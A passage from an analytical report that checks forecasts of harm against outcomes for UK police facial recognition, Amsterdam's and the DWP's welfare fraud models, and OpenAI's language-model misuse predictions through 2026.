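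The database uses a different program, made by Cognitec. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested it with pictures of the same volunteers. The laboratory ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in a collection of about 180,000 photographs, so any candidate above the threshold was a false match. The table shows the percentage of those searches that returned a false match, except for the last row, which comes from searches for people who were in the collection. Thresholds for Cognitec's program are not comparable with those for NeoFace, because each program calculates its scores differently.

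| Person searched for | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.4% |
| White women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 14.9% |
| Asian men | 0.0% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 15.8% | 38.6% |
| Asian women | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 20.9% | 48.0% |
| Black men | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 6.2% | 26.8% |
| Black women | 0.0% | 1.2% | 9.9% | 38.5% | 71.6% |
| Correct matches found, all groups | 91.9% | 97.4% | 99.0% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

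With men and women combined, the false match rate at a threshold of 0.8 was 5.5% for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. Black women had by far the highest rate, about 100 times that of white women. At a threshold of 0.7, the ratio fell to about five, but the gap between Black and white women grew from about 10 percentage points to 57.

These errors would affect women and minorities in the database most, because the false candidates usually belong to the same group as the person in the picture. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who the false candidates would be if police searched for each group in proportion to its share of arrests. Black women made up about 1% of the arrests it used, but at a threshold of 0.7 they would be 9% of the top false candidates. White men made up 69% of arrests and would be 29% of the candidates. The laboratory also cautions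 that whom police search for can affect the balance between groups more than the algorithm does.

The real database is about 100 times larger than the test collection, which gives each search more chances to find a lookalike. The true rates at a given threshold could therefore be higher than those in the table.

The Home Office described the problem more mildly, saying that at the setting police use, the software was more likely to include some groups incorrectly "in a limited set of circumstances". Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the department and the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policy between forces, refused to disclose the setting. But the Home Office said that at this setting the software finds a true match in over 99% of searches. In the laboratory's results, the rate was 97.4% at a setting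 of 0.85 and reached 99% only at 0.8 and below. If the department's figure comes from this test, police were probably searching at settings where the laboratory found large racial differences.

### Who knew about the bias, and when

Wilding and Boffey report that Home Office tests in 2022, after a 2021 update to the database's software, had already found more false matches for women than for men and different results for different racial groups. The department commissioned the NPL's work in winter 2023. Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under.

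The chiefs' council then ordered a higher threshold, which it said significantly reduced the bias. The share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that the searches were no longer very useful, and the council reversed its decision the following month.

The passages Wilding and Boffey quote from the council's documents do not separate correct matches from false ones, so it is unclear how many good leads forces lost when the threshold was raised. In the laboratory, raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 eliminated all false matches and lost about seven in every 100 correct ones, which suggests that many of the lost leads were worthless. But the volunteers' pictures were mostly clear, and a correct match from blurred CCTV footage may score too low to pass the higher threshold. Forces may therefore have lost more correct matches than the test suggests.

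The public learned of the test in December 2025, when the Home Office published the results alongside a consultation on new laws. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) had found out only the week before. In its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the ICO said it was disappointed not to have heard earlier despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police.

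The Home Office reported that the chiefs' council had updated its impact and equality assessments in response to the test, but it cited no earlier published assessment that mentioned the disparity. The regulator's surprise also suggests that none existed. The racial disparity in false matches therefore counts as missed on the public record. An unpublished assessment may have mentioned it, but the people whose photographs were in the database could not have read it, and, as with ArriveCAN, this report does not count knowledge inside government as a warning in an assessment.

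The failure in Bridges was different because South Wales Police had not looked for bias. By late 2024, national police chiefs had found bias and briefly applied a remedy, so a published assessment could have stated the size of the disparity and the drawbacks of reducing it.

### Misidentifications and the position in 2026

Police have intervened after some mistaken matches by live cameras. At the December 2017 deployment that Bridges challenged, two of the ten possible matches were wrong, and officers intervened in one of those two cases. In London, Metropolitan Police cameras wrongly identified Shaun Thompson, who campaigns against knife crime. He says officers detained him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. He was suing the force in December 2025, according to Wilding and Boffey.

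Harm from searches of the Police National Database is harder to trace. By November 2025 forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches, but nobody knows how many people police had questioned after a false match. The Association of Police and Crime Commissioners, whose members oversee police forces, also knew of no one harmed, but attributed this to luck rather than design, DIGIT reported.

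The Home Office argued that officers' checks protected the public from the bias, much as South Wales Police had in court, but it still asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the searches. The inspectors reported in November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises coverage in the Guardian, reports that some investigators did not know that a match is only a lead that needs checking before anyone acts on it. Others did too little to confirm matches, and in a small number of cases officers relied on them too heavily and took inappropriate action. Some users also searched with blurred pictures or pictures containing several faces. These findings do not show how often the wrong person came under suspicion, but they weaken the claim that human review reliably corrects the software.

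In March 2026, the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) called on all forces to test routinely for bias from the software, its training data or the choice of people on a watchlist. In November, the government promised new laws and an independent watchdog in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

The Home Office has also bought a replacement for the Cognitec program. It says police can use the new software at settings with no significant differences between groups, and had expected to introduce it in 2026. However, the inspectors found in their November report that the search algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

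## Welfare fraud scoring in Amsterdam and the United Kingdom

Amsterdam and the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) each built a model to predict which benefit applications were fraudulent or wrong. Unlike South Wales Police in 2017, both tested their models for bias and found some. Amsterdam stopped using its model, Smart Check, in November 2023 after trying it on about 1,600 applications. The DWP kept its model, which checks requests for early payments of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for working-age people on low incomes.

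### What Smart Check was meant to do

In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and passes suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. An investigation can delay money the applicant needs. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reported jointly by the newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

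City officials began designing Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's first reading. They wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of their investigations. They also wanted to avoid a repeat of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the national government used an algorithm to build risk profiles and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud. Most of those parents were migrants or the children of migrants.

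Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each piece of information, so staff can see what raised a score. It used 15 pieces of information, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses on file. The designers left out nationality, sex and age, and tried to avoid details that can indirectly reveal ethnicity, such as postcodes. The model flagged anyone who scored above 0.56, according to Lighthouse Reports' technical account of the investigation, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

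The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, so, as in Allegheny County, the model could repeat any bias in the old decisions. The city also admitted that its staff had to use subjective judgement when they labelled a case "investigation-worthy". More than half of the files had that label, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7%, so the files were not typical of people on welfare.

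### Who approved the plan and who opposed it

The city assessed Smart Check more thoroughly than any other authority described so far had assessed its system. Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the system's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, lists a DPIA, a human rights assessment, an AI impact assessment and an information security check. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

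The Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others that represents people on welfare in Amsterdam, objected to the experiment. City staff first showed it the plan in the autumn of 2021, and its comments led the city to use fewer pieces of information and to leave out age. But after three meetings the council stopped taking part, and in March 2022 it wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and "should be discontinued". It called the algorithm disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

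Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected in early 2023. The city had by then corrected the model for nationality, but he warned that it could still treat smaller groups unfairly, such as women with a migration background, or only those in certain postcodes. These biases would be hard to detect because smaller groups leave fewer people to compare. He also thought it illegitimate to judge people by a prediction of their behaviour, even if the model passed every bias test.

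The council and de Zwart doubted that the city could make the model fair, and they were closer to the truth about this than the bodies that approved the model. Neither predicted the particular bias that the pilot later showed.

### The first bias test

In May 2022 the city's analysts tested the model on applications from the previous year. Specialists checked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. These checks showed which flags were wrong, but the city still had to decide what counted as fair treatment. The table gives four measures from Lighthouse Reports for the original model.

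| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate whom it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest that the model was unfair to people without Dutch nationality, and the fourth that it was unfair to Dutch people. The measures give conflicting results because a larger share of the non-Dutch applications in these data was worth investigating (the figures imply about 60%, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones). When these shares differ, an imperfect model can't make every kind of error equally common in both groups.

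The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly. It rejected the fourth as too concerned with efficiency. By the chosen measure, the model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

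The analysts ran the same test on the caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing people with software. The caseworkers had the opposite bias, more often wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals.

### How reweighting works

The team knew that the city would cancel the project unless they could correct the bias, so they gave some training cases more influence than others. Suppose that in the old files, investigators labelled 60 of 100 people with a non-Western nationality as suspicious, and 40 of 100 people with a Western one. A model trained on these files will tend to give higher scores to people with traits that are common in the first group, even if it never sees anyone's nationality.

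A standard form of reweighting counts each of the 60 suspicious non-Western cases as 0.83 of a case and each of the 40 unsuspicious ones as 1.25. In the Western group, it counts each of the 40 suspicious cases as 1.25 and each of the 60 unsuspicious ones as 0.83. Each group then has the equivalent of 50 suspicious and 50 unsuspicious cases. As a result, nationality no longer predicts the label in the training data, and traits linked to nationality lose some of their effect on the score.

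Amsterdam's analysts shifted the weights in these directions. When they tested the new model on past applications, people with Western and non-Western nationalities were almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged. Internal tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The correction widened the difference in the fourth measure and increased an existing bias against full-time parents. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in describing such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed. But reweighting does not by itself make a model more accurate.

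### The live pilot

The city piloted the corrected model on new applications in 2023, from April to July according to the register entry, or from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. This time a flag could lead to a real investigation, but only after an employee confirmed that it was justified.

Smart Check flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed, so the model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than other applicants. The journalists found that the model also disadvantaged applicants with children, which the city had not checked for in its bias analysis.

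The city's own account is more favourable to the model. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the municipality's research platform, the final evaluation found that Smart Check seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer wrong flags, but could not determine whether it discriminated. The journalists' account is easier to check because it relies on counts of right and wrong flags that the city supplied and Lighthouse published. Neither comparison with caseworkers is very reliable, because Smart Check fully replaced the caseworkers' first reading during the pilot and nobody screened the same applications by the old method. The city also could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results when it reran them for the journalists.

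### Why the correction could fail on new applicants

Reweighting corrects a pattern in old files, and the pattern may be different among new applicants. Nationality was not an input to Smart Check, so the correction had to work through traits such as earlier benefits or the number of addresses. If most people with several addresses in the old files had a non-Western nationality, the corrected model would treat several addresses as less suspicious. If many new applicants with several addresses are Dutch, they would also benefit from the correction, while non-Western applicants with few addresses would gain nothing. The model can therefore favour either group, depending on who applies.

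The old files also contained a far higher share of suspicious cases than the city could expect among new applicants. For example, a model might flag 80% of the applications that deserve investigation and 20% of the others. If 50 of 100 files deserve investigation, it flags 40 correctly and 10 wrongly. If only seven of 100 new applications do, it flags about six correctly and 19 wrongly. Lighthouse Reports concludes that Smart Check's threshold was too low for the applicants in the pilot. Raising it would have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction.

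Part of the change may have been chance. If half of 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of all applicants, a 22% difference would mean about 88 women and 72 men were wrongly flagged. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance in a model that treats both sexes alike. The 10% is an assumption, but the example shows why the city's evaluators could reasonably call their bias analysis inconclusive. A pilot this small also could not have shown that the model was fair.

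### Why Amsterdam stopped

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. He and others wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the city council in late November 2023 that he had decided to end the pilot. He later said that he would have found it hard to justify a pilot whose algorithm "contained enormous bias", and that other parties would have been right to criticise him.

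"Enormous" overstates the evidence. But the model had also failed at its main purpose, reducing investigations, so the city had little benefit to weigh against even a moderate risk of discrimination. The city roughly estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Caseworkers went back to screening applications, with the same biases that the city had measured in 2022. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, called this "a bit like no decision". His objection is fair, especially since the pilot model and the caseworkers had both erred against women and Dutch nationals. The city promised a report on bias among its staff but has postponed it several times.

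The register entry now lists Smart Check as out of use, but it still includes the claims that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and selects applications better than staff do. The city last edited the page in September 2025, almost two years after it stopped the pilot, and did not add the pilot's findings.

### The UK model for Universal Credit advances

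New claimants who cannot manage until their first Universal Credit payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. By the end of 2019 the department suspected fraud in almost 100,000 requests, worth between £98 million and £147 million. It used to require an in-person meeting before paying, but those meetings stopped during the pandemic and fraud rose again.

The department responded with several new controls, including a model trained on older claims that investigators had judged. The model estimates the chance that a request is fraudulent and sends high-risk requests to an employee, who approves or refuses them. The department began using it in May 2022, according to *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog.

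The employee receives no risk score and does not know whether the model selected the request, because the department mixes in some low-risk requests as a control. This protects against excessive trust in software better than Amsterdam's training and written instructions do, since staff cannot defer to a score they never see. They could still judge groups differently for reasons of their own.

In its DPIA for the model, DWP warned that the old claims might contain "socially constructed biases, inaccuracies and mistakes". It also warned that profiling could produce outcomes people would see as unfair, and that claimants might not know that software had profiled them. Its data protection officers added that the model could delay an advance or lead to a refusal. The published text, much of it blacked out, does not name a group that might suffer. DWP did not consult claimants, saying that information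 about its controls would help fraudsters.

### Public assurances and the internal analysis

For several years the department asked the public to trust tests that it would not publish. The Public Law Project, a British legal charity that had pressed for the details, notes in *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* that the department mentioned a fairness analysis in an annual report but published only its conclusion, that the results did "not present any immediate concerns". According to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2024), a minister refused in December 2024 to publish the equality impact assessment from before the launch, again on the grounds that publication would make the model less effective as a control.

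The same month, the charity obtained an 11-page fairness analysis from February 2024 through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality in whom the model selected. The department therefore knew of these disparities when it gave its reassurance. They were not necessarily unfair, but outsiders could not judge this without the figures.

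Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee concluded that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) had "not yet done enough" to understand the effects of machine learning, and that DWP promised to publish its analysis of bias. As a result, DWP published *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025.

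### What the 2025 figures show

The assessment compares each group with a larger one. The first column of figures shows how many times as likely the model was to refer a member of the group to staff. The second shows how many times as likely staff were to refuse the advance after a referral. The department counts a referral as correct if staff then refuse the advance.

| Group | Compared with | Referral | Correct referral |
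|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

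The striking figure for people aged 66 and over matters least, because they made up only 0.1% of the data. The result for people aged 55 to 65 is more serious. The model referred them almost three times as often as people aged 35 to 44 and was correct about them much less often. The department acknowledged that for people over 44 the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect".

It calls a result good when both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1. Both are below 1 for couples, so that result counts as good. But the model referred couples almost as often as single people, and its referrals of couples were only a quarter as likely to be correct. If more than about 21% of the referrals of single people were correct, an honest couple would have been more likely than an honest single claimant to face a needless check. The department did not publish the percentage of single people's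 referrals that were correct.

Amsterdam and the department might each have rejected the other's conclusion. The British model referred non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and staff then refused about the same share of those referred in each group. By Amsterdam's measure, non-UK nationals were therefore more than twice as likely to be wrongly flagged, a wider gap than the one that led Amsterdam to correct its model. Amsterdam's uncorrected model flagged non-Dutch applicants 1.5 times as often as Dutch applicants, and those flags were 1.1 times as likely to be right. Both ratios are above 1, so the result would have counted as good under the British rule.

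These ratios do not show how many people the gap affects. In the Amsterdam test, the model flagged between a third and a half of applicants. The British department withholds the number of referrals. If it refers only a small fraction of requests, a large ratio could involve few people.

The 2025 analysis tested only one characteristic protected by the Equality Act, age. It did not test race, sex, religion, sexual orientation, pregnancy or gender reassignment. It looked at reported illness and couples, but not at disability or marriage as the law defines them. Too few of the people the model referred had answered the department's optional equality questions to test these characteristics. The department could survey a random sample of claimants, so Amnesty International went too far when it told the Public Accounts Committee that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for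 discrimination". Until the department runs such a survey, its assurance cannot cover these characteristics.

### The department's case for continuing

DWP argues that it must protect public money and that checking every request by hand would slow payments for everyone. It also says the disparities may arise partly because fraudsters lie about their circumstances, which can make false requests resemble those of a particular group. That is possible, but it explains the nationality result better than the age result. If fraudsters often pretended to be 60, more of the referrals in that age group should have been correct.

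The department also reports that the model finds fraud 2.9 times as effectively as a control sample, which it says combines high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If that meant equal numbers, the ratio could not exceed two, so the department probably adjusted the figures or sampled each group at the same rate. Either way, it compared the model with random selection, which is much easier to beat than the caseworkers whom Smart Check had to outperform.

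Later figures weaken the argument from savings. Peter Schofield, the department's most senior official, told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. Trendall (2026) calculates in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that this is under 0.2% of the advances paid each year. Schofield said the department's other improvements had prevented far more fraud. He did not disclose the model's cost.

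The department's best argument is that the consequences of a wrong flag are mild. The median delay was one day for honest claimants whose requests staff approved after a referral, whereas applicants in Amsterdam could face a home visit. On that basis the department found only "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept the model, but promised to retrain it to reduce the differences by age and nationality. The decision is defensible if a wrong flag really does no more harm than a day's delay.

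### Reviews and disclosures up to late 2026

In December 2025 DWP added the model to the UK's algorithm register. In the part of the form for risks and how DWP will reduce them, the department repeats that there are minimal concerns and lists no risks, although its own DPIA lists several. DWP withheld many of the technical details.

The IMA, which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain after Brexit, examined complaints about nationality bias and closed the matter in August 2026. Its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that classified evidence from the department showed that nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". This rules out the direct use of nationality as a cause of the disparity, but the disparity remains. Smart Check did not use nationality either, and its first version was still biased against people from other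 countries.

In July 2026 the department sent MPs a further assessment, which covered the model's effectiveness, and the Public Accounts Committee published it in September, according to the committee's listing for DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). In October an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and with what results for each protected group. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave no figures and so left the question about fairness unanswered. It stated that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This is consistent with the advances model, which refers requests to staff for a check before payment.

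Fraud in Universal Credit has fallen, but this is weak evidence about the model. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) reports that overpayments fell from 9.7% of spending on the benefit to 8.5% in 2025–26, and attributes most of the fall to less fraud involving earnings.

The department is extending the approach. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) counted four more models in development or testing, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department was testing a model to choose existing claims for its review programme. In 2024–25, 80% of the claims that staff reviewed under that programme were correct. A good model could therefore spare many honest people a review, as Amsterdam hoped Smart Check would.

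### Outcomes and the evidence still needed

| System | Risk | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart Check | Wrong flags for people with a migration background | Averted | The city found the bias in a test without consequences, changed the model and later stopped it |
| Smart Check | Wrong flags for women and Dutch nationals | Partly foreseen | The city planned to watch for bias in the pilot but did not expect it to reverse |
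| Smart Check | Wrong flags for parents | Missed | The city's bias analysis did not cover them |
| Smart Check | More investigations than before | Missed | The city predicted fewer |
| UK advances model | More needless checks on older people and non-UK nationals | Partly foreseen | The DPIA warned of biased data but, in its published text, named no group |
| UK advances model | Late payments to honest claimants | Foreseen | Data protection officers warned of delays, and the median was one day |
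| UK advances model | Refusals of honest claimants | Unrealised | The same officers warned of refusals, but the department counts every refusal after a referral as correct |
| UK advances model | Bias by race or sex | Unrealised | The general warning of bias covers it, but the 2025 analysis did not test for it |

Smart Check is the best-documented example of averted harm in these cases. The city has a dated test that showed the first bias and a record of the correction, and it ran a live pilot before deciding to stop. That decision came too late for applicants whom the model wrongly flagged during the pilot. Their files could show how many had to hand over bank statements, receive a home visit or wait for money.

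The two "unrealised" labels for the British model mean little, because the published figures could not have revealed either harm. The department could look for wrongful refusals in its own records. It decides on advances separately from Universal Credit claims, so some people whom staff refused an advance as suspected fraudsters may later have passed the checks for the benefit. A large number of such cases, especially in one age group or nationality, would suggest that staff had turned away people who needed the money.

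Checking for delays would similarly require the department to publish the longest waits for each group, because some claimants could wait for weeks even if the median is one day. To measure how delays affect people, researchers could compare claimants who scored just above the model's threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be almost alike except that staff checked only the first, so if more of the first group fell behind with their rent, the referral would be the likely cause.

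## OpenAI's language models: expected misuse, emotional reliance and sycophancy

Since 2019, OpenAI has published forecasts of the harm its language models might do, and enough time has passed to check many of them. The early forecasts were about people using the models to harm others. Lawsuits that began in 2025 concern a different danger, that ChatGPT could harm its own users' mental health. OpenAI described a form of that danger in 2024 but had no standard test for it until late 2025.

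### GPT-2 and the fear of mass disinformation

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and can therefore write passages. In February 2019 OpenAI announced one called GPT-2 but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed four malicious uses that worried the company: misleading news articles, impersonation, abusive or faked posts on social media, and spam and phishing. The company expected such models to make disinformation campaigns cheaper. GPT-2 was unreliable, producing a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit.

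OpenAI released four sizes of the model over nine months, starting with the smallest, and looked for misuse along the way. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe this search in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. They sorted possible abusers by skill and resources, from curious amateurs, to programmers who could build a spam tool, to well-funded groups such as those sponsored by governments. They then monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation.

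Amateurs and programmers talked about misusing GPT-2, but Solaiman and colleagues found no sign that either group had built anything. The researchers thought press coverage had prompted the talk, which had declined by mid-May. They concluded that threats from these two groups were "not as immediate as we previously thought". They could not monitor state-sponsored groups in the same way, and they knew several governments had experimented with the model.

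The staged release probably did not avert mass disinformation. From November 2019 anyone could download the full model, and six months later OpenAI still knew of no successful misuse by the groups it could observe. The forecast had not come true by then because the model was too hard to control, which was the case whether or not OpenAI held it back.

Solaiman and colleagues made a more specific and more accurate prediction. They thought the difficulty of controlling the model would encourage someone to build a public service for producing text at scale, and that an easy interface could let unskilled people misuse it. They did not know when this would happen. OpenAI opened such a service itself in June 2020.

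### What the GPT-3 paper expected

The service ran on GPT-3, a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, discusses misuse, bias and energy use. The possible misuses it lists include misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent student essays, abuse of legal processes, and pretexting, in which a swindler invents an identity or story to win someone's trust. The researchers reasoned that many of these schemes had needed people who could write well, and that a good language model would remove that limit.

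The researchers did not think the danger was immediate, because the models' output was still too unreliable. Suppose a disinformation bot writes sensibly 99% of the time. If it posts 1,000 messages a day, about 10 will be gibberish, and a person has to read all 1,000 to find them. The researchers expected later models to be consistent enough to interest criminals, which would make the harm likely.

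The researchers also measured bias. For example, GPT-3 was more likely to continue a sentence about a person's job with a male word than a female one for 83% of the 388 occupations they tested. They did not discuss what long or intimate conversations with the model might do to the user.

An early sign of that danger came in October 2020, when The Register, a technology news site, reported that an experimental medical chatbot based on GPT-3 had told a mock patient to kill themselves. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a survey by researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere, cites the report and also warns that people who think of a chatbot as human may rely on it too much. Developers could therefore have read about this risk more than three years before the first lawsuit against OpenAI over a user's suicide.

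### The misuse OpenAI found by 2022

In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022), OpenAI compared its expectations with almost two years of experience. It reported that it had stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, often for purposes other than political disinformation. OpenAI had not anticipated some of this misuse and had expected some of it to be rarer. Its two examples were spam for dubious medical products and users who role-played racist fantasies.

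Spam was on the 2019 and 2020 lists, so OpenAI had foreseen this type of misuse but underestimated how common it would be. The role play is harder to classify because the GPT-3 paper warned that the model might produce prejudiced text as a result of its training data, whereas these users deliberately asked for it. They were also using the model for their own entertainment, which the lists of spammers and propagandists did not cover.

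The wrong emphasis had affected OpenAI's safeguards. The company limited how much text GPT-3 could produce at once because people had written long misleading articles by hand in earlier influence operations. A pilot study then showed that the limit had little effect on violations of OpenAI's rules. The company came to believe that short posts, which could draw attention to misleading content, might be the greater risk.

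OpenAI did not publish the number of cases of each type, so outsiders cannot check how much the mix of cases differed from its forecast. Its examples still show why a company should revise an assessment after launch, because neither the racist role play nor the ineffective length limit would have been easy to discover without users.

### Influence operations in 2025 and 2026

The feared wave of disinformation had not appeared by 2022, but the forecast set no time limit. OpenAI has published reports on malicious users since 2024. It rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo devised before he joined the company as an investigator. An operation at level 1 stays on one platform and does not spread beyond its own audience. The mass media carry its content at level 4, prominent people amplify it at level 5, and it provokes a policy response or violence at level 6.

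None of the first five operations OpenAI exposed scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The table also includes later ratings from OpenAI and from accounts of its reports by CyberScoop, the Council on Foreign Relations and Bot Mutiny (*OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations*, 2026).

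| Report | Operation | Level |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel | None above 2 |
| February 2025 | Chinese operation that placed articles criticising the US in Latin American media | 4 |
| June 2026 | Chinese campaigns on American debates about technology | 1 and 2 |
| August 2026 | Russian accounts that promoted a supposed expert institute | Low end of 3 |
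| October 2026 | Russian operation that ran a research centre in Latin America as a front | 5 |
| October 2026 | Iranian operation that published articles under invented names | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

These are the cases that OpenAI detected and chose to publish, so they don't show whether the average operation has become more effective. OpenAI is also assessing the misuse of its own product, and CyberScoop notes that the company is not a neutral party on the campaigns against American data centres.

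OpenAI gave the October 2026 Russian case its highest rating so far, but the case only partly fits the 2019 forecast. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that people in Latin America wrote much of the front centre's research, apparently without knowing that they worked for Russians. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, but also to forge leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings. Some of the false claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them.

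In one case, the operators said they had sent Peruvian schools a fake official email telling them to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned a controversial nationalist. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. OpenAI cautions that the operators also took credit for events they had not caused.

The Iranian operation is closer to what OpenAI feared when it held back GPT-2. Its operators used ChatGPT to improve long English articles about the US-Iran conflict, then pitched them to editors under seven invented names. OpenAI found almost 100 published or republished articles. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the operators write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

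This result also casts doubt on the lesson OpenAI drew in 2022, that short texts might be worse than the long ones it had first worried about. The Iranian operation's long articles reached level 4, while its short comments attracted little attention. In the Chinese operation of February 2025, articles in Latin American media may likewise have reached far more people than the social media posts did.

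Good text was rarely enough to attract readers. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes posts from a single AI-generated batch, some of which received tens of thousands of views and others almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seemed to matter more than the text. The same report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. The model refused, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without it.

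On the evidence up to late 2026, OpenAI therefore partly foresaw the use of its models for disinformation. It correctly expected propagandists to use language models to write news articles and fake posts. But it expected cheap text to be the main cause of harm, whereas the most successful operations depended on access to real news outlets. OpenAI itself said these operations closely resembled those from before AI.

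### Fraud

Fraud received less attention than disinformation in the early forecasts, but its victims are easier to identify. OpenAI's February 2026 report describes a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, that was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements for a fake dating service aimed at young Indonesian men. An AI chatbot posing as a receptionist flirted with those who replied and sent them to the messaging app Telegram. There, scammers using ChatGPT pressed them to pay for increasingly expensive "tasks", then invented fees to take whatever money they had left.

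The scammers also asked the model to translate between supervisors who spoke Chinese and workers who spoke Indonesian. In a second case, scammers posed as lawyers who could recover money lost in earlier scams, and they used ChatGPT most often to translate messages. This is close to the GPT-3 paper's reasoning that a shortage of people who could write well had held criminals back.

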